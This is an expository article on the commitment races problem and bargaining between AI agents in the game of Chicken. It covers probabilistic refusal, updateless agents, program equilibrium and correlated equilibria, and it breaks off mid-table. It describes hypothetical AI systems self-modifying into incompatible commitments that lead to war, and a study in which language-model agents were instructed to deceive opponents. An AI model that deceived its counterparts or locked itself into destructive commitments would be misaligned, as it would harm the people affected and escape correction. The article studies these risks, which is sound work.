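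### The commitment races problem

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best-known statement of the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He is concerned with agents that choose solely by the expected consequences of their actions, which he calls "consequentialists", using the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do. Such an agent ignores history, including whether someone deliberately made its present options worse.

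Kokotajlo describes consequentialist agents as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. In Chicken, a consequentialist that learns the other agent has committed to Dare will swerve, since a payoff of 2 is better than a crash. Knowing this, another consequentialist will want to commit before it learns of any commitment that would make it swerve. This creates a *commitment race*, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

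Which agent is "first" in this race depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose agent A locks in Dare on Monday without having thought about agent B, and B locks in Dare on Tuesday without having learned about A. They crash because B didn't know that A had already committed. Now suppose that A instead spends Monday reading B's code and works out that B will lock in Dare on Tuesday. A then swerves, although B has not yet done anything.

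In the second case, A's skill at prediction puts it at a disadvantage. An agent that knows nothing about its opponent may get its way against one that can predict it perfectly, so agents have a reason to commit before they have thought very much. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let their joint winnings grow, and each gains by stopping just before the other does. Agents in a commitment race would likewise be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

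Agents can end up in conflict even if none of them wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying, but they define bullying differently. One considers a demand fair if it is no more than the *Nash bargaining solution* would give, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later the two systems meet, and their commitments force them into war.

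These definitions can conflict. Suppose two agents must divide 100 hours of computing time. The first could use all 100 hours, but the second has work for only 50, and each agent's gain is the number of hours it uses. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 66.7 hours and the second 33.3, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first agent insists on 66.7 hours and the second on 50, their demands total 116.7 hours. Each agent is asking only for what it considers fair, so it sees the other's larger demand as bullying.

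Kokotajlo considers the objection that advanced agents would not be foolish enough to make such commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early applies while they are still less capable than they will later become. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He answers that AI systems could make more devastating commitments, and make them more credibly, by changing their code. Some would also be harder to retaliate against, and concern for reputation might restrain them less. He adds that people do fight costly battles, especially where no authority can stop them. One might also hope that any system fooled by "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many bad arguments that it would be harmless. He replies only that one should not count on it.

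One reader of the post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side refuses to look. A driver can put on a blindfold, and then his opponent gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that the blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because a driver who wears it must act on whatever he believed beforehand. Two drivers who each expect the other to be watching can still both refuse to swerve.

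Kokotajlo described his claims about the problem as vaguely stated and weakly held. He has shown that consequentialist agents have a reason to race to commit, but not how often they would make incompatible commitments. That depends partly on how quickly one agent learns of another's commitment.

### What a delay does

The following model is the author's own illustration. Each agent independently picks a random moment, within an interval of length 1, to lock in Dare. The other agent sees the lock after a delay *d*. If an agent sees the other's lock before making its own, it swerves instead. The model assumes that agents never mistake a false lock for a genuine one.

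If the two moments are less than *d* apart, neither agent sees the other's lock in time, and they crash. They are at least *d* apart with probability (1 − *d*)², so the probability of a crash is

1 − (1 − *d*)² = 2*d* − *d*².

With *d* = 0.1, this is 19%. It is almost double the delay because either agent could be the one that locks second.

In the other 81% of cases, one agent gets 7 and the other gets 2, for an average of 4.5. Each agent's expected payoff is therefore 0.81 × 4.5 − 0.19*L*, or 3.645 − 0.19*L*. The table compares this with the expected payoffs if one or both agents stay out of the race, assuming that the agents play the mixed equilibrium if neither races.

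| | Payoff if *L* = 0 | Payoff if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3.65 each | −15.36 each |
| Only one races | 7 to the racer, 2 to the other | 7 to the racer, 2 to the other |
| Neither races | 4.67 each | 5.96 each |

When a crash causes no loss beyond the missed payoffs, each agent does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with less than if neither had, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With *L* = 100, an agent should race only if it expects the other to stay out. Deciding whether to race is then another game of Chicken, with the same selection problem as the original. The switch between these two cases happens at *L* ≈ 8.7, where racing against another racer gives the same payoff as staying out.

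A severe crash therefore gives agents a good reason not to race, but it does not determine which one should hold back. If each is confident that the other will hold back, both race and crash 19% of the time.

Competition over timing makes this worse. Suppose an agent's opponent still locks at a random moment in the interval. If the agent locks in the middle, it crashes with probability 0.2, and its expected payoff is 3.6 − 0.2*L*. If it locks at the start, it crashes with probability 0.1 and wins otherwise, so its expected payoff is 6.3 − 0.1*L*. The start is the best moment to lock, so an agent that is going to race should lock then.

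But the other agent can reason in the same way. If both choose a moment in the first half of the interval, the delay is twice as large a share of the time they are choosing from, and the probability of a crash rises to 36%. If both choose from the first fifth, it is 75%, and if both choose from the first tenth, they are certain to crash. Faster communication reduces the risk only if the agents do not respond by committing proportionally sooner.

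### Yielding only some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent's commitment. An agent that always yields to a committed opponent makes committing profitable. It could instead yield just seldom enough that the opponent gains nothing by committing.

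Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and a second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the second player commits to rejecting anything less than $6, while the first thinks $5 each is fair. In the first player's place, Yudkowsky would offer the $6 with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The second player's expected payoff is then slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, the amount a fair split would give. By the same calculation, a demand for $9 should succeed slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Committing earlier does not help, because the probability depends on the size of the demand, not its timing.

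This policy copes reasonably well with small disagreements about fairness. A player who refuses every demand above $5 will get nothing when facing an opponent who sincerely believes that $5.10 is fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the player rejects that demand only about 2% of the time.

Carrying the policy over to Chicken requires a view of what is fair. Suppose it is the 6 that each agent gets when both swerve. If an agent has committed to Dare and the other dares in reply with probability *r*, the committed agent expects

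7(1 − *r*) − *Lr* = 7 − (7 + *L*)*r*.

This is no more than 6 if *r* is at least 1/(7 + *L*). At exactly that probability the committed agent breaks even, and at anything higher it would have done better to accept mutual swerving. An agent that swerves for sure against a committed opponent gets 2. Refusing some of the time lowers this by (2 + *L*)/(7 + *L*):

| Cost of the crash, *L* | Probability of daring in reply | Payoff to the agent that refuses this often |
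|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/7 (14.3%) | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1/17 (5.9%) | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1/107 (0.9%) | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,007 (0.1%) | 1.005 |

The threatened agent loses less than 1 on average under this policy, however bad the crash is, because it can refuse less often when the crash is worse. But when the opponent has already committed and *L* = 100, the agents crash about once in 107 meetings, compared with about once in 10,609 in the mixed equilibrium.

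The required probability also depends on what the agent considers fair. If it considers 4.5 fair, because an equal chance of each pure equilibrium would give that payoff, it must refuse with probability 2.5/(7 + *L*), which is 36% when *L* = 0 and 2.3% when *L* = 100.

The policy is itself a commitment. Once the opponent has committed to Dare, swerving for certain has a higher payoff than swerving most of the time, so a consequentialist would abandon the policy just when it was needed. Schelling calls such a commitment a threat, because it binds an agent to a reaction instead of an action. The policy is a milder version of the follower's plan in the discarded equilibrium, which was to dare whatever the leader did.

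Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out such a policy is rational. In 1984 Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and enslaves the other by always carrying out his threats. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the bomb's owner can see the change. But one day the owner forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gets him a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it.

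Yudkowsky's answer relies on *logical decision theory*, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. On this view, refusing a threat is rational because the procedure that produces the refusal also determines which threats other agents find worth making.

If the policy works perfectly, it removes the gain from committing, so agents that know about it may not commit at all. That can stop the race, but it leaves them in the original simultaneous game of Chicken, with no commitment to react to. They still need some other way to coordinate on a safe equilibrium.

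### Opponents that committed without knowing

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies bargaining between AI systems, objects that the policy works only if the other party knew of it before committing. An agent might expect most opponents to yield, lock in Dare for that reason, and then meet one that follows Yudkowsky's policy. The commitment would turn out badly, but it was not obviously foolish given what the agent believed. The agent may even have avoided learning more about its opponents to keep that knowledge from weakening its position.

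Agents with unfair demands can also copy the defence. A defender says it must refuse unfair demands or others will take advantage of it, and an aggressor can give the same reason for never compromising on its large demand. If both commit before learning about each other, neither adjusts.

Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited, because the aggressor gains nothing by hurting it. DiGiovanni called this trivially true and said that the agent can still suffer a great deal from an opponent already committed to carrying out its threat. He expects such commitments to be rare, since an agent that made one would probably need unusual values and little to lose. He would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and focus on making bargaining failures less harmful, through measures such as safe Pareto improvements.

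In Chicken, his objection matters most when both agents have committed early to Dare. They are then certain to crash, and Yudkowsky's policy can't help because neither agent adopted it. If one agent does follow the policy, the danger is smaller because that agent still swerves most of the time.

Yudkowsky's policy gives an opponent a reason to accept his idea of fairness. Martín Soto argued that an opponent could commit to a higher-level policy of punishing other agents in proportion to how far their idea of fairness is from its own. Agents that adapted to this policy would adopt the opponent's idea instead. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently intelligent agents would try to outdo each other in this way. He said that if he met one that did, he would refuse, so that it gained nothing from its extra sophistication. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave like that, but saw no reason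 to assume that most of them would.

Soto's wider argument concerns *updatelessness*. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given its initial beliefs and follows it whatever it later learns. Learning about a threat can't make the agent give in unless its policy already called for that. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Some theorists hope that updateless agents would avoid commitment races, because information could no longer hurt them.

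Soto thinks this only makes the initial beliefs more important. An agent that adapts to what others do loses bargaining power, while one that refuses to adapt may be stuck with a bad policy. No general rule removes this trade-off. An agent that initially believes others are predicting it and will adapt to it has good reason to be stubborn, and if it is updateless, it will stay stubborn even after meeting an equally stubborn opponent.

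In the Chicken table, suppose an agent assigns probability *p* to its opponent having already locked in Dare, and expects it to swerve otherwise. Locking in Dare then has a higher expected payoff than waiting and swerving if *p* is less than 1/(3 + *L*), the same threshold as in the mixed equilibrium. With *L* = 100, the threshold is 1/103, so two updateless agents that each estimate *p* at 1/200 will both lock in Dare, and neither will reconsider when it discovers its mistake.

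A defender of updatelessness replied that such an agent could choose a policy of learning from experience if that looked best at the start. Soto answered that the agent would still judge that policy by its initial beliefs, which are likely to leave out much that matters in a world full of other agents. He accepts that some policies may be safe enough in practice for the agents people are likely to build.

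Another proposal is for agents to honour the commitments they would have made behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing who they were or what they wanted. They would presumably have rejected destructive races. But there may be several reasonable ways to construct the veil, each slightly better for some agents than for others. Agents could then race again, this time to commit first to the version that favours them.

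### Whether more capable agents would solve it

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that the problem has a good general solution even in theory. He says he has worked on it intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and that others seem stuck at about the same place. He thinks Yudkowsky explained his own choice in one game but not how to turn it into a theory that covers other cases. Dai finds it plausible that capable agents would simply try to win commitment races as cleverly as they could, perhaps while also trading and cooperating. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to solve the underlying problem either, and that he had been describing properties a solution should have.

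*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) makes the optimistic case that the agents are under no real time pressure. An agent need only commit before it reads the other's commitment, so it can put off reading and think for as long as it likes. Two agents that do this carefully should make nearly compatible demands.

In the post's example, two sides divide a pie, and each commits without looking to a share and to a graduated punishment. Suppose both claim 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The punishments reinforce each other until both sides have *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), which gives *x* = 47. An overlap of two percentage points therefore destroys 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

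This idea is useful for disputes over something divisible. In Chicken, an agent can't claim slightly too much, because it can only dare or swerve. It can make a smaller concession only by changing the probability that it dares, as in Yudkowsky's policy, and any positive probability carries some risk of the full crash.

The post's author soon began to doubt the argument. The next day, the author added a note giving it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. Three days later, the author added another note describing a flaw that might defeat the argument. A careful agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had committed without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception cannot encourage opponents to commit if they don't know it exists.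 But if careful agents adopt it, committing blindly becomes advantageous again. One reader replied that refusing to yield punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding, even if the resulting agent can no longer change its mind. The author thought this might be right but was unsure how a refusal could influence a simpler agent that couldn't predict it.

Greater intelligence may not be enough to prevent bargaining failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a better result in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one because they failed to bargain successfully.

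Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to handle commitments better than people do, but he is not sure that developers will build such agents. They might instead build consequentialists or systems that learn to bargain from people. Dai pointed out that people are poor models because they often give in to threats, even empty ones. Kokotajlo agreed, but noted that kidnapping for ransom is uncommon in most countries even though most people would pay to free someone they loved. Governments suppress it, and societies of AI agents might develop similar institutions.

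The two sides now agree on more than their first exchanges suggested. Probabilistic refusal removes the gain from a commitment if the opponent knows about the policy in advance and responds to incentives. Nobody has shown that it works against opponents that committed without knowing about the policy, and the theory behind it is incomplete. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, an Astral Codex Ten post about voters bargaining with a candidate, quotes a defender of logical decision theory who says the analysis needs theorems nobody yet has the framework to prove. In 2026, DiGiovanni was still working on a general qualitative model of how agents bargain when they can commit (*A high-level model of AI bargaining*). The two sides mainly disagree about what advanced agents will believe about one another when they first become able to make binding commitments, and decision theory alone cannot settle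 that.

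## The view that conditional commitments between readable programs solve the problem

A *conditional commitment* depends on what the other agent has committed to, which weakens the incentive to enter a commitment race. On this view, each agent should submit a program that reads the other's program before acting. Neither agent then needs to commit first, and they can reach a safe equilibrium even though they act at the same time.

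Shops make conditional commitments when they promise to match any competitor's price. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) describe how conditional commitments can conflict. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other, not on the resulting action. Each advertisement must then specify one price for each advertisement the competitor might place.

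### Programs that match

John von Neumann observed in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to games. Each player submits a program, and a computer gives each program the text of the other and runs both. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

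Tennenholtz's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1.

The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose the shared cluster accepts programs instead of requests, and that each company can check that the program it reads is the one that will run. Each company also submits a sealed number, either 0 or 1. Both submit this program:

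```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    if the two numbers match:
        row dares, column swerves
    else:
        row swerves, column dares
else:
    Dare
```

The programs compare their texts, find them identical, and then compare the numbers to decide which one dares. If either company picked its number at random, the numbers match with probability one half, so the other company can't bias the result. Kalai and colleagues propose this kind of lottery because it needs no outside party to toss a coin. The copies can take different roles because each can check whether it is running for the row player or the column player.

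Each company expects 4.5 from this arrangement. If one submits a different program, its opponent dares, and the best it can do is swerve and get 2. Neither company gains by deviating, and the two programs never crash.

The companies can do even better by replacing the lottery with an instruction to swerve. Two copies of that program get 6 each, and a company that deviates still gets at most 2. Mutual swerving is now an equilibrium, because a company that switched to Dare would change its program's text, and the other program would respond by daring.

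### Why exact matching is brittle

This works only if both companies submit the same text, character for character. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would break it. Writing the test the other way round, as "if the programs differ, dare; otherwise swerve", would also break it.

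In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch does no harm beyond the lost cooperation, since both programs defect, as the players would have done anyway. In Chicken, a mismatch makes both programs dare, so a stray space can cause a crash between two companies that intended to make the same agreement.

Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner contained such words but defected anyway. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

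### Programs that look for a proof

One repair is to test what the other program will do, however its author wrote it. Patrick LaVictoire announced this approach on LessWrong, in a joint paper with Mihaly Barasz and others called *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their basic program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The equivalent in Chicken is:

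```
if there is a proof that the other program swerves:
    Swerve
else:
    Dare
```

When two copies of this program meet, each swerves only if it can prove that the other swerves. This seems circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circularity. A proof system cannot in general prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", because that would amount to proving its own reliability. According to the theorem, whenever the system can prove this for a particular statement *P*, it can also prove *P* itself.

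Let *P* be the statement "both programs swerve". The argument then has four steps:

1. If there were a proof of *P*, both programs would find it and swerve, so *P* would be true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of *P*.
4. Both programs find that proof and swerve.

Extra spaces no longer matter, because they don't affect what anyone can prove about the program. The pair is also an equilibrium, because an opponent that provably swerves gets 6, while any other opponent faces Dare and gets at most 2.

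A real program can't search for proofs forever. Oesterheld told Filan that Andrew Critch had extended the result to programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. The two programs can have different limits, provided both limits are high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalised such programs in the proof-checking language Lean.

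The outcome depends on which proof the program looks for. Oesterheld pointed out that the logic treats the two actions as labels, so the same argument can lead to the bad outcome. Consider a program that dares if it can prove that the other dares, and otherwise swerves. Two copies of it will crash, even though each swerves by default, because the same four steps apply when *P* is "both programs dare".

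Proofs may also be hard to find. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general procedure can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and that another agent can't interpret a neural network's parameters. Oesterheld and Filan both regard the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs. Filan was unsure whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, so it is unclear how far the result applies to agents built on language models.

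### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also predict another by running it. The obvious version runs the other program and copies its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solved this by having the program act without simulating with a small probability ε. In Chicken, his program becomes:

```
with probability ε:
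    Swerve
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one and copy its action
```

When two copies meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain swerves, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so both agents swerve. The method resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

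Suppose an opponent dares with probability *d* against this program. If ε is tiny, the program dares about equally often, because it copies a fresh run of the opponent. The opponent therefore expects

6 − 3*d* − (3 + *L*)*d*²,

which is highest when it never dares. This is the same expression that superrational agents maximise, but here the opponent doesn't have to be superrational, because the program makes sure that its behaviour comes back to it. Swerving remains the best reply for any ε up to 3/4.

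The two repairs also work with each other. Suppose one program swerves if it can prove "if this program swerves, the other one does too". It can easily prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either swerves at once or copies the other program's move. Both programs therefore swerve. Designers can use different methods, as long as they aim for the same outcome.

### What the folk theorem allows

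Kalai and colleagues proved a general result about conditional commitments, known as the *commitment folk theorem*. A player's *minmax* payoff is the lowest payoff that the other player can hold it to, and a pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the cells in the payoff table. The theorem states that, for any finite two-player game, there is a set of possible commitments that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax payoff. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still choose to play the ordinary game.

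Tennenholtz had already proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise independently. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) found that simulation-based programs can achieve the full range of outcomes if they share a source of randomness, but not otherwise.

In Chicken, the harshest thing an agent can do to its opponent is to dare. The opponent's best reply is to swerve, which gives it 2. Each agent's minmax payoff is therefore 2, however bad the crash is. Every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both agents at least 2 can be an equilibrium:

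| Agreement | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6 | 6 |
| Row dares, column swerves | 7 | 2 |
| Row swerves, column dares | 2 | 7 |
| Even lottery between the previous two | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Row dares half the time, column always swerves | 6.5 | 4 |
| Both swerve, except for a crash with probability 4/(6 + *L*) | 2 | 2 |

A program equilibrium isn't necessarily safe. The last agreement is absurd, but no agent can gain by abandoning it alone. It leads to a crash two-thirds of the time with *L* = 0 and nearly 4% of the time with *L* = 100.

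The theorem shows that the agents could sustain a safe agreement, but it doesn't help them choose one. Ordinary Chicken has three equilibria, and the version with programs has infinitely many. These include the two original pure equilibria, because Duclaux and colleagues prove that players can still reach any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore each other. For example, one company can submit "always dare" and the other "always swerve", and neither gains by changing its program.

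Conditional commitments improve the agents' chances of coordinating. Mutual swerving can now be an equilibrium, and because it treats both agents equally, it is a much better focal point than anything in ordinary Chicken. Two designers who have never spoken might well both choose it. But a designer who expects the other to give way would still prefer to go straight and get 7. And when the agents have different costs or needs, several agreements may reasonably count as fair.

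### Programs with different agreements

Suppose that one company submits a program that swerves if the other program is identical and dares otherwise. The second company thinks that priority should go to whichever company registered with the cluster first, which happens to be itself. If the other program is identical, the second company's program dares when its company has priority and swerves when it doesn't. If the other program is different, it dares. Each program would avoid a crash with a copy of itself, but when the two meet, both dare because their texts differ.

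Better ways of reading programs don't solve this. If the first company switches to a program that looks for a proof that the other will swerve, it finds none, because the second company's program has priority and dares. The first program then dares too. If the first company uses Oesterheld's program instead, they crash with probability 1 − ε. In both cases the programs can read each other, but they have conflicting rules for who should yield.

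Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts. Each can sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to do so without communication and fairly likely to if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. A failed property sale leaves both sides where they started, but in Kalai and colleagues' general construction, players whose agreements differ play the strategies that hold each other to the minmax payoff, which in Chicken means both dare.

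A designer can limit the damage by making the fallback milder. Oesterheld expects that players in practice will often aim for different compromises and punish each other a little. In Chicken, an agent can punish a little by daring with some probability *p*. An opponent that rejects the agreement then gets 6 − 4*p* by swerving or 7 − (7 + *L*)*p* by daring. The agreement holds if neither is more than the opponent would get by accepting it. For *L* = 100, the smallest sufficient probabilities are:

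| Agreement | Opponent's payoff if it accepts | Fallback dares with probability | Crash if both programs use this fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6 | 1/107 | 1 in 11,449 |
| Even lottery | 4.5 | 3/8 | 14% |
| Opponent always swerves | 2 | 1 | Certain |

The less an agreement gives the opponent, the more severe the fallback must be. Two designers who both want mutual swerving can therefore use mild fallbacks, which make a mismatch between their programs almost harmless. This is a strong practical argument for choosing mutual swerving and a mild fallback, but it doesn't make the opponent choose the same. The probability in the first row is also the one that Yudkowsky's policy gives if an agent considers 6 fair, and against a program that always dares, the mild program does no better than that policy.

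Timing can matter here too. A company that publishes its program before the other has written one becomes the leader and can commit to "always dare". The companies may then race to publish. To prevent this, someone has to make sure that both submit before either can read the other's program. Safe Pareto improvements also rely on conditional commitments, but they leave the choice of equilibrium open.

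### Language models as readers and writers of programs

These ideas were mostly theoretical until language models could write and interpret code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models could read strategic programs. Models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

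The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and still 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters. The models were therefore following the logic of the programs and not just recognising famous strategies by name. They were less accurate when the programs involved randomness, which is a concern for any agreement that uses a lottery.

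An accuracy of 88% would be too low for Chicken with a severe crash. Suppose an agent concludes that its opponent will swerve, and such conclusions are correct 88% of the time. With *L* = 100, it expects −5.84 from daring and 5.52 from swerving. The models tested are now well behind the best ones, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But daring is the better choice only if the agent is right more than 99% of the time.

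Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the agents wrote new programs to play ten rounds. From the second stage on, the agents could read the opponent's previous program and see how earlier stages had gone. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing of three types of agent. They told one type to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deception or exploitation, and the third to use deception where it helped.

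The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, so the starting mix determined which type survived.

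The agents' programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. The agents adapted between stages instead, and all but 9.9% of their later programs reacted to the opponent's previous one. Adapting between stages is sensible in a repeated game but impossible in a single game of Chicken. The study is therefore good evidence that models can read and write conditional strategies, but little evidence that two models would choose compatible ones at the first attempt.

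Lin and colleagues also used language models to write programs, and their method succeeded in several standard coordination games. But the method repeatedly improves one agent's program while holding the other's fixed, so it doesn't address the main difficulty in Chicken, which is that neither program is fixed when the designers choose.

In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player submits a strategy in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself.

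The three highest-scoring strategies were all conditional. "Mirror", which shares with opponents that would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. A strategy that always shared scored 48.08, and one that always took everything came last with 40.43. This supports the basic case for conditional commitments, since neither unconditional strategy did well against opponents that could read it.

The second and third strategies show how sensible rules can conflict. "Cooperation coalition", which scored 59.01, refuses to share with anyone who is generous to exploiters. "Chivalry", which scored 57.65, treats others as they would treat someone who always shares. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers, so Chivalry takes from it. Chivalry shares with those sharers, so Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry. Both rules are meant to protect cooperation, but each requires punishing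 the other. In this game the two strategies lose only the benefits of sharing, but in Chicken, two rules that punish each other would cause a crash.

Glass also simulated how the mix of strategies might change over time. When selection strongly favoured successful strategies, the population settled in one of two states. From 79.6% of 2,000 random starting points, it reached a state in which Cooperation coalition thrived and unconditional sharers almost disappeared. From the rest, it reached a state in which Chivalry protected unconditional sharers. As in the naming game, separate populations could therefore settle on rules that clash, even if each is cooperative.

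Even a single rule can fail to determine the outcome. When two copies of Mirror meet, they could both share or both take, and either outcome would be consistent with their strategy. The judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the judge, not to the strategies. Two agents playing Chicken might have no common judge, so each would have to interpret both strategies for itself. When Glass repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as judges, the two agreed on 76 of the 81 decisions. Every disagreement among the three judges was over a borderline case of how one conditional strategy should classify another.

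## The view that a shared random signal should choose

Two agents that can't interpret each other's programs may still be able to observe the same coin toss. Suppose the cluster's operator tosses a coin shortly before midnight and shows both agents the result. On heads, the row agent dares and the column agent swerves. On tails, they do the opposite. They never crash, and each has an expected payoff of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. The coin coordinates the agents as an ownership label would, but it favours neither in advance.

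### Why nobody has to enforce the coin

Each side of the coin selects one of the two pure equilibria, so each agent does best to obey the coin if the other does, even after losing the toss. Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974. It is a rule for sending signals to the players under which each does best to follow its signal if the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's signal reveals nothing about another's.

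A weighted coin also prevents all crashes, but the result is less fair. If the coin favours row 70% of the time, row expects 5.5 and column expects 3.5.

Aumann (1987) argued that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium even without a shared signal if they have a *common prior*, meaning they started with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including each other's choices. Two agents that are each certain the other will swerve have no common prior, so his theorem doesn't rule out a crash. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) cites an objection by Gul that a common prior is hard to justify unless something earlier in the game produced it. A coin with known odds can produce one.

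However, the public coin's expected payoff of 4.5 is slightly less than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium, and much less than the 5.96 that the mixed equilibrium gives when *L* = 100. The coin does worse because it never selects mutual swerving, the outcome with the highest total payoff.

### Private recommendations

A *mediator*, a third party that draws an outcome at random and tells each agent its part, can include mutual swerving in the draw. Suppose it draws one of three equally likely cards: "both swerve", "row dares, column swerves" and "row swerves, column dares". Both agents know what the three cards are, but each learns only its own part of the card drawn.

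An agent that receives Dare knows the other has received Swerve, so it obeys. An agent that receives Swerve can't tell whether the other has Swerve or Dare, and the two are equally likely. With *L* = 0, its expected payoff is 4 if it swerves and 3.5 if it dares, so it also obeys. Each agent's average payoff is 5.

More "both swerve" cards would raise the average, but too many would tempt an agent that receives Swerve to dare. Let *s* be the probability of "both swerve" and *t* the probability of each one-sided card, so that *s* + 2*t* = 1. An agent that receives Swerve obeys if

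6*s* + 2*t* ≥ 7*s* − *Lt*, which means *s* ≤ (2 + *L*)*t*.

Each agent's average payoff is 6*s* + 9*t*, which is highest when *s* is as large as this condition allows. That gives

*s* = (2 + *L*)/(4 + *L*) and *t* = 1/(4 + *L*).

A crash card would only lower the payoffs, because it would take probability from the other cards without relaxing the condition. For a whole number *L*, the best deck therefore has 2 + *L* "both swerve" cards and one of each one-sided card.

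| Cost of the crash, *L* | Both swerve | Each one-sided outcome | Payoff to each | Payoff in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
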